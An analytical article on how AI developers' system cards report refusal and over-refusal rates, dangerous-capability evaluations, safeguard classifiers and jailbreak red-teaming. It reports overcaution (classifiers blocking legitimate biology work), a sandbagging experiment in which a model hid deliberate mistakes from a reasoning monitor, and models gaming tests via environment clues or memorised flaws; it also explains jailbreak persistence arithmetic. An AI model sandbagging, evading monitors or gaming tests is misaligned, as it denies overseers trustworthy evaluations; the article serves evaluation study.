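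The same problem affects xAI's 2025 promise to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. The first imaginary model would meet that limit on the easier test and far exceed it on the harder one. xAI chooses the questions, so it also determines how hard the limit is to meet. Readers would need the same information about the prompts behind a refusal score from Google or Meta before they could compare it with a competitor's.

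The results also depend on how much a model reasons during testing. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting ChatGPT allows, because most people use the models that way, while Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers. The companies also forbid different things, and a single average can combine very different harms. A model that writes gory fiction too readily could lose as many points as one that gives bomb-making advice.

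OpenAI changes its policies, graders and prompts over time, so it warns that scores from even its own earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with new ones unless it repeats them in the new table. Anthropic also notes that updates to its tests have changed the scores of older models. A chart of scores taken from each model's original card could show a steady improvement that came partly from changes in the tests.

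### The cost of refusing

Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 show why a harmless response rate should be reported with an over-refusal rate. Through the API, Sonnet 5 gave harmful help in 3.33% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 5.33%, but Sonnet 5 also declined 0.59% of legitimate requests while Fable 5.1 declined none. Which model has the better balance depends on how much harm Fable 5.1's extra answers could do and how much the users Sonnet 5 refused needed help. On claude.ai, however, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures.

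The claude.ai system prompt also increases refusals of legitimate requests. Suppose people send Fable 5.1 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. At the rates Anthropic measured, the system prompt would reduce harmful answers from about 53 to 5 but increase refusals of legitimate requests from zero to about 340. That may well be worthwhile, especially if some of the harmful answers would have been serious. But a table containing only harmless response rates would reflect the 48 prevented answers and omit the 340 refusals.

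OpenAI charts the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and being helpful on legitimate ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to add excessive or judgmental warnings to its answers. Such warnings can make an answer to a legitimate question little better than a refusal, but a count of refusals would miss them.

Anthropic's over-refusal figures are now so close to zero that the test can barely measure further improvement. They also exclude the classifiers, which can block far more legitimate requests than the model would refuse. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5 declined 0.01% of legitimate requests through the API and 0.59% on claude.ai. But in the released product, separate classifiers checked for biology and cybersecurity topics and could switch the user to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's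 *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a test in which the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the same question later received a normal answer.

Independent testers had the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, in some cases switching to the weaker model partway through. These are not strictly over-refusal rates, because some of the questions may have involved work that Anthropic intended to block. But they were measured on the product with its safeguards on, so they better indicate what a biologist would have experienced than the 0.59% figure does.

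Anthropic itself concluded that it had blocked too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still barred dual-use work (legitimate research that could also help an attacker), such as virology and toxicology. The change would not affect the model's scores on the refusal test, because the test leaves out the blocks.

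In its main card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. An outsider cannot tell how much of the increase is better protection and how much is extra caution without knowing how many of the blocked requests were legitimate.

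### Comparisons that hold up

Refusal scores are best used to compare successive models from one developer, tested on the same prompts and under the same settings. The comparison should come from a single table in which the developer has retested the older models.

Anthropic's table meets these conditions. Through the API, the share of prompts that drew harmful help rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1. The increase is well outside the stated margins of error, so refusal training alone protected Fable 5.1 less well on this test. On claude.ai the two models were practically tied. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tested both without those safeguards. Through the API, they gave no harmful help on 96.94% and 97.09% of prompts. That gap must come from chance or minor differences in the test, so a gap this small between two other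 models may not mean anything.

OpenAI's comparisons tend to favor newer models because its test set draws on cases that existing models handled badly. Suppose two models are equally safe overall but mishandle different requests. A test made up entirely of the older model's failures would give the older model 0% and the newer one 100%. OpenAI's set is less extreme, but it is biased in the same direction. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations, and some of any improvement could come from the choice of prompts.

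A decline on this test deserves attention for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on gore (76.5%, compared with 82.7%) and sexual content (91.4%, compared with 97.0%). OpenAI says it applies a further safeguard in ChatGPT to keep graphic sexual material from users, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that users saw more of it.

Testing one model with its safeguards on and then off also separates what the model refuses from what the surrounding system blocks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with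 full production safeguards had refused throughout. A user of the finished product would have noticed no difference between the early and updated variants on these requests, but with the early one, blocking them would have depended on the classifiers. SecureBio received the first variant on 26 October and updated ones on 6 November, less than two weeks later.

Refusal scores can therefore go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Both companies published new cards, and the September scores do not carry over to the new models. Comparing different developers' models requires giving them all the same prompts, as the testing company Gray Swan does in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which also covers Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

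## How system cards report dangerous capabilities

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out how much harm a model's help could do, because refusal scores only show how often it declines to help. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the evaluation scores along with their judgment of which capability thresholds the model has reached. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, so developers infer this from harmless substitute tasks.

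### From a threat to a verdict

OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra gives enough detail to follow the company's reasoning from start to finish. The reasoning starts with the threat behind the framework's "High" threshold, a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore tests whether Astra can supply that skill. It also uses the biology results as a guide to chemical weapons, because biological attacks could do more harm.

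Developers then choose a proxy, a harmless task that requires the same skill as the dangerous one. The largest of OpenAI's four proxies is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

OpenAI based its thresholds on the scores of human experts. On the virology questions, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score that separates the top fifth of those experts from the rest. It used the same rule for two of the other tests. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted as the group's answer.

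| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, multiple choice | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108, short answer | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

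Before deciding how to classify a model, a developer has to elicit its best performance, for example by trying different prompts and tools. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as "High" as a precaution.

The scores justify caution but don't precisely estimate the danger. OpenAI thinks two of the tests, on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The 36.4% threshold comes from only 12 scientists, so it depends on the score of about the third-best one. More fundamentally, the tests don't measure uplift, because a novice whose chatbot answers as well as a virologist still has to do the lab work by hand. OpenAI says further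 studies of people working in real labs could change its conclusion.

### What refusals hide

Adjusting for refusals reverses the result of the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's raw score was 38 out of 60 (63.33%), well below the threshold. It refused or only partly answered another 16 questions, and counting those as correct raises the score to 54, or 90%.

That total is an upper bound. To reach the 80% threshold, Astra would have needed to know the answers to ten of the 16. With four choices per question, it would have gotten about four right by guessing.

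SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the total instead. By that method, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, which also passes. The other three tests give the same result with or without an adjustment, so only the tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals.

Differences in method can still mislead anyone comparing reports. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, scored about 61% on the virology questions, up about three percentage points from the older model by SecureBio's own method. A reader who compared that 61% with OpenAI's adjusted 63.11% for the older model would see a small decline instead.

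A helpful-only model should make the adjustment unnecessary, but removing the refusal training can also change other abilities. OpenAI used a helpful-only model in the tests for its higher biological threshold. That model scored 0.35 on a test about the function of a human protein, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary model, but did slightly better than the ordinary model on a test about viruses and their hosts. OpenAI based its assessment on the higher result in each case. Anthropic found that its own helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the dangerous biology tasks.

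Models might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for earlier models, although the experiment doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests, because here it was following instructions.

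### Could the models help create new weapons?

Both companies judged that their September models were below their higher biological thresholds, which concern new weapons. They reached that conclusion in different ways.

OpenAI relied mainly on four automated tests in which the model predicts how proteins or viruses will behave, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on the human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on viruses and hosts. Three of the tests are new. OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls those thresholds preliminary. The tests also measure the threat only indirectly, and one concerns viruses that infect only bacteria.

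OpenAI is dropping an older test in which the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. One reason is that some interim versions of the model inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test environment. A good score could have come from that clue, though Astra got none right.

By contrast, Anthropic's automated tests found strong biological design skills in Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In one test, the model designed RNA sequences and predicted how they would perform, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the best of 57 specialists who took the same test. In another, on the shells of viruses, it exceeded the level that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic regards such skills as necessary for designing new weapons but far from sufficient.

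A planning exercise also showed that the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

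Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model could not replace a world-leading specialist, largely because of what experts noticed while working with it. They rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. The median rating from the biology experts was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers said that it made overoptimistic plans and rarely produced new ideas. It also presented guesses as firm figures and sometimes misreported published findings.

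These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a specialist, because a team without one would probably miss the errors. But the judgement rests on a few people who did not always agree. Of the three chemistry experts, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third rated its help at 0. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but suspects they were more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts used. If so, the exercise made the finished model look less dangerous than it is.

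In June, Anthropic had already called this verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its card for the previous model, Mythos 5, and said that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It responded by restricting more kinds of biological research than it had for weaker models. It kept those restrictions for Fable 5.1 and, three weeks later, for Claude Opus 5.5, on which it reached the same verdict. The formal verdict therefore matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic had tightened its safeguards before deciding that any model had reached the threshold.

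Google publishes its capability assessments in separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it judged that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. Google found the model's answers about CBRN weapons accurate and occasionally usable, but generally too incomplete to significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources. Google added a lower CBRN threshold in April 2026, so the November result doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the new one.

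### Different verdicts on hacking

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more visibly about hacking. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", its highest level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company assessed Mythos 5.1 under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on how it meets its legal duties. Anthropic put the model in the lower of two risk tiers. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to that tier but had not yet shown any new offensive ability.

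OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on real software. Its experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system through flaws that nobody had yet discovered. They supervised the work but gave no hints. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

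Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own tests used different targets and let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. The case for "Critical" would have been much weaker if OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone.

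Anthropic's card describes no comparable experiment. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, but it started from crashes that Anthropic had already found and didn't have to get past the sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. In another test, it looked for flaws in patched open-source programs and gained the highest level of control over 17 of them, which is still short of a complete attack. These results don't show whether Mythos 5.1 would have failed where Astra succeeded. Anthropic still added extra safeguards against offensive hacking because it was cautious about its own verdict.

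### Shared benchmarks

The two companies report four tests under the same or similar names, but each company runs them in its own way, which makes their verdicts harder to compare.

| Test | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.78%, or 63.11% adjusted; threshold 31% | 58%; threshold 22.1% |
| Protein packaging | 5,000 solved examples to learn from; below the threshold | No solved examples from the test set; above the threshold |
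| ExploitGym | Limit on text produced, none on time | Limits of two and six hours |
| ExploitBench | 100%, pooling five attempts at each flaw | Full exploits in 222 of 410 separate attempts |

The virology scores come closest to being comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI took their thresholds from the same group of experts, but Anthropic uses the group's average score and OpenAI uses a score near the top. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Small gaps between scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated the software for this test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and that of Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

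Anthropic's model passed its version of the protein test and OpenAI's Astra failed another, but the results aren't directly comparable because the versions differed in setup and scoring. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, developed both. In each, the model predicts whether altered forms of a harmless virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy, will still assemble properly. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 solved examples and web access, then measured how well it ranked 1,100 new variants on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528 and needed 0.600 to pass. Anthropic gave its model no solved examples from the test set and no internet access, and measured how well it separated variants that assemble from those that don't.

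Much of the apparent win comes from the thresholds. To pass Anthropic's threshold, a model only has to beat a basic use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins. ESM-2 scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the task, so Astra would easily have passed a similar threshold there, though it had the advantage of the solved examples. Neither result shows which model is better at the task.

ExploitGym contains 869 known software flaws, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%, or about 368 of them. Anthropic stops its model after two or six hours, which favors fast models even if they write a lot. OpenAI sets no time limit but caps how much text its model can produce, which favors models that write little, even if they are slow. Both companies use an AI judge to confirm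 that the attack exploited the intended flaw, but Anthropic's judge is always the model under test, so a model that wrongly approves its own work would get a higher score.

### How ExploitBench can mislead

The two companies' results look furthest apart on ExploitBench. The benchmark tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. For each flaw, a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to gaining the ability to run any program, which counts as a full exploit.

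OpenAI gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts ends in a full exploit. Suppose a model reaches all 16 milestones in one attempt and four in each of the others. OpenAI's method scores it 100% for that flaw, though it reached an average of 6.4 milestones per attempt, or 40%.

Anthropic reports averages like this one. Mythos 5.1 reached a mean of 11.80 milestones in ordinary runs, and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep going if it stopped early. Across both settings, it produced full exploits in 54% of runs. To see what OpenAI's method might do to that figure, suppose that every flaw is equally hard and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one full exploit in five attempts is then:

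1 − (1 − 0.54)⁵ ≈ 98%

Real flaws differ in difficulty, which lowers the result. At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on the same 54% of flaws and never on the rest, so extra attempts would add no full exploits. Its score under OpenAI's method could therefore be anywhere from a little over 54%, with credit for partial progress, to nearly 100%.

OpenAI's perfect score doesn't by itself show that Astra is more reliable than Mythos 5.1. It means that Astra produced a full exploit for every flaw at least once in five attempts, which a model could do while failing the other four times. Astra probably did much better, since it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. Anthropic also publishes a score based on several attempts at each flaw, but it uses three attempts where OpenAI uses five. Under the same simple assumptions, three attempts would give a score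 of about 90%.

Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory that was already public. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier exposure to public flaws may have inflated the score, so it built a newer version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is more informative than the perfect score because one company tested both models on flaws they were less likely to have seen.

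### From claiming safety to assuming danger

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results on dangerous tasks and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for instance, matched or beat experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below "High". Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. The companies seldom said what result would have changed their minds. Stein-Perlman also thought they made too little effort to bring out their models' full abilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

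OpenAI took a different approach the following month with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice, but applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic now reasons the same way about its lower biological threshold.

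Assuming that a model has dangerous capabilities largely answers Stein-Perlman's objection. A weak test can be enough to justify precautions, even though it is a poor basis for saying that a model is safe. If the developer's assumption is wrong, the main result is unnecessary safeguards and more over-refusal, which is far less serious than leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

The objection still applies to the higher thresholds, which developers continue to claim their models do not reach. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is "High" but not "Critical" in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) tended to agree but was not confident. He noted that scores for the lower threshold had fallen slightly since the previous model, and worried that the model might recognise tests or hold back. Outsiders can at least see from OpenAI's published thresholds which scores would have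 counted as a warning. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results mattered to the verdict.

Developers keep adding experimental tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is enough to explore an idea but would be too little to rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

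When a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, readers may learn less about what the model could do if someone stole its weights or got past its safeguards. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has really crossed a threshold. The assumption is also much easier to make for a company that runs its models on its own computers. It can add classifiers and release the model anyway, whereas an open-weight developer that took the same precaution might have to withhold the weights.

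## How system cards report tests of the safeguards

A developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, or that safeguards make the model safe to release even if it has them. A developer that makes the second argument has to show that its safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all switched to the second argument for biology within about three months, saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

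To make that argument, a company has to prevent misuse through its own service and keep extremists from stealing the weights, since a thief could run the model without classifiers. Stein-Perlman found every company's claims about theft weak, because they either did not claim to withstand hacker groups or made claims he considered dubious. For instance, Anthropic's security standard at the time excluded many of its own insiders from the threats it covered. He thought the evidence about misuse through the service was better, at least from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their system cards have since added much more of it.

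### What the classifiers catch and what they block by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI both screen conversations in two stages. A fast check of all traffic flags conversations on dangerous subjects, based partly on patterns of activity inside the model. A slower AI model then examines the flagged conversations and decides what to block.

Two figures describe how well such a system works. Coverage is the share of harmful examples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate examples it blocks. Anthropic explained how it balances the two in a post about Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a network to test it. They should allow benign work, such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many low-risk requests,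 as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers did so well on its coverage test that the test can no longer show any improvement. They blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic took the defensive examples from the traffic of two older models. People may bring harder security work to a stronger model, so the classifiers may block them more often than the test suggests.

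Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 usually falls back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier blocks a cyber request. According to the card, the classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 would have. Someone who doesn't try to evade the classifiers therefore gains almost nothing from Fable 5.1's hacking skills.

The most useful figures on GPT-6 Astra's whole system come from SecureBio, whose results OpenAI includes in its September system card. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. OpenAI thus roughly halved the share of unwanted answers, but the share of benign requests that the system refused rose almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%.

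The 82.9% success rate is well below the result of OpenAI's own test, in which Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreak attempts seeking the most severe kind of biological help. OpenAI ran that test with the classifiers off, so the model alone scored higher against jailbreaks than the full system did on ordinary requests. The likely explanation is that SecureBio would refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model does give can vary considerably in risk.

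### Attacks on the safeguards

Coverage tests use examples the developer already knows. Developers also have people and programs attack the safeguards to find out what a determined person could do.

OpenAI publishes scores for jailbreaks against the model alone. Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in biology and 91.5% of those seeking cyber help, compared with 10.3% and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the cyber comparison in its announcement of Astra, but the gap exaggerates the progress because the attacks were designed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI limited another source of bias by taking half of the attacks from a program that it had not used in Astra's training.

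Anthropic's automated test includes the classifiers. An AI attacker gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards block it, and can go back and try something else. A separate check determines whether the attacker achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, which Anthropic retested on the same tasks.

Both companies also hired outsiders. Anthropic names Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, while OpenAI describes its testers as four private organisations.

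| Attacker | Target | Effort disclosed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |
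| Four private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| OpenAI's automated attackers | GPT-6 Astra | About 200,000 chip-hours for one part of the work | New jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, which OpenAI then addressed |

These are good results, but each depends on what the company counted. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one involved permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy also allows. In four of those ten sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the card reports no trial of the weaker model alone, a test that would have settled whether the four sessions were harmless.

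The phrase "universal jailbreak" also has a strict definition. In 2025 Anthropic defined the most worrying kind as one that gets past the safeguards to extract detailed and accurate information on most questions in a subject. Testers could get several dangerous answers without finding a jailbreak that does this. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks help that its policies forbid, then how much of the model's ability remains. The second check is reasonable because a jailbreak that badly weakens the model is of little use to an attacker, but "none found" then means that no jailbreak passed OpenAI's own test.

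The amount of testing effort also matters. Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks for one person, and a criminal group could spend far longer. OpenAI's 200,000 hours would keep a single A100 chip, a standard AI processor, busy for nearly 23 years, but computing time can't be converted into an equivalent amount of human ingenuity. The jailbreak tests in Anthropic's card concern hacking, while OpenAI reports attack results for both hacking and biology. For biology, Anthropic lists its protections and refers readers to its August Risk Report for why it considers the remaining risk low.

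### Why one success rate misleads

Fable 5 returned to the market in July, after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". Attackers can try more than once, so some may still succeed.

Suppose a safeguard stops each attempt with probability 0.999, and that attempts are independent. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 attempts is:

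0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Small differences between high success rates turn out to be very large:

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of stopping all 100 | Chance of stopping all 1,000 | Chance of stopping all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

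"Over 99%" could describe any row of this table, so the figure doesn't distinguish between them. In one of its tests, OpenAI addresses this problem by giving the attacker a budget of several attempts and passing the model only if it resists all of them. It then charts how the pass rate changes as the budget grows, which gives much more information about persistent attackers than a single average does.

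The results of real attempts are correlated. An attacker can repeat a technique 1,000 times and get nowhere if a classifier reliably recognises it, but a technique that works may work every time, and the attacker can pass it on to others. A safeguard that fails at random once in 1,000 attempts has the same average failure rate as one that always fails against one technique in 1,000, but the second is far more dangerous once somebody finds that technique. Testers therefore look hard for universal jailbreaks.

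One success is also seldom enough for an attacker. OpenAI believes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. An attacker who needed ten answers and succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would have to make about 10,000 attempts on average, which account monitoring should detect. If a developer banned each account after 50 attempts, each account would have about a 5% chance of even one success. But an attacker who could open 20 accounts could still make 1,000 attempts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to return after a ban.

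By the same arithmetic, Trajectory Labs' clean test result is good evidence against an easy jailbreak but weak evidence against one that rarely works. If a technique had worked once in 2,000 requests, the testers would have had about a 96% chance of seeing it work at least once in 6,500. If it had worked once in 20,000, they would have had about a 72% chance of missing it. Their requests were also related, so they amounted to fewer than 6,500 separate trials.

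### How serious is a jailbreak?

Developers and hackers often disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Readers had no agreed scale for judging whether this was a jailbreak.

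Anthropic has proposed one for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four measures:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
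- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic adds up the four scores to find a minimum level. It can raise that level, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but it can never lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw. Comparing a jailbreak with current tools is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a fixed baseline. As other companies' public tools improve, a jailbreak of Anthropic's model becomes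 less severe on this scale even if Anthropic fixes nothing.

Discoverability raises a similar difficulty. A technique can score 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Giving secret techniques a low score rewards private reporting, which Anthropic encourages through a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit security flaws to companies. But someone else may find the same technique independently, and the company may not learn of it until the damage has begun.

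The framework is an early draft, and Anthropic applies it to its own products. As of September, the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out jailbreaks at level 3, "High", or lower. Readers would learn much more from a count of confirmed jailbreaks at each level and the time it took to fix them. If OpenAI used the same scale, readers could also compare the two companies, which is impossible while each uses its own criteria.

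### Different safeguards for vetted users

Both companies relax some safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI's card reports that, under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a software flaw is real. For users of Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, it completed 92%. Daybreak Blue still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, many of them presumably outside the programme's purpose.

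Anthropic offers vetted organisations Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. When it released version 5.2 in November, Anthropic said it had recently expanded its verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

Restricted access eases the conflict between coverage and false positives, because a developer can give a hospital's security team help that it refuses to strangers. It also makes vetting a safeguard. An attacker who takes over an approved account no longer needs a jailbreak for much of this work. OpenAI plans for stolen accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. It describes how people apply, but doesn't report how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users misuse their access, and attack tests on the public version can't measure either.

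### What Google, Meta and xAI disclosed

Stein-Perlman compared the companies' biological safeguards in 2025. He judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence of robustness, though neither had made a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind used classifiers too, but its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think contained almost nothing about them. It didn't specify whether they blocked harmful answers or how often they failed.

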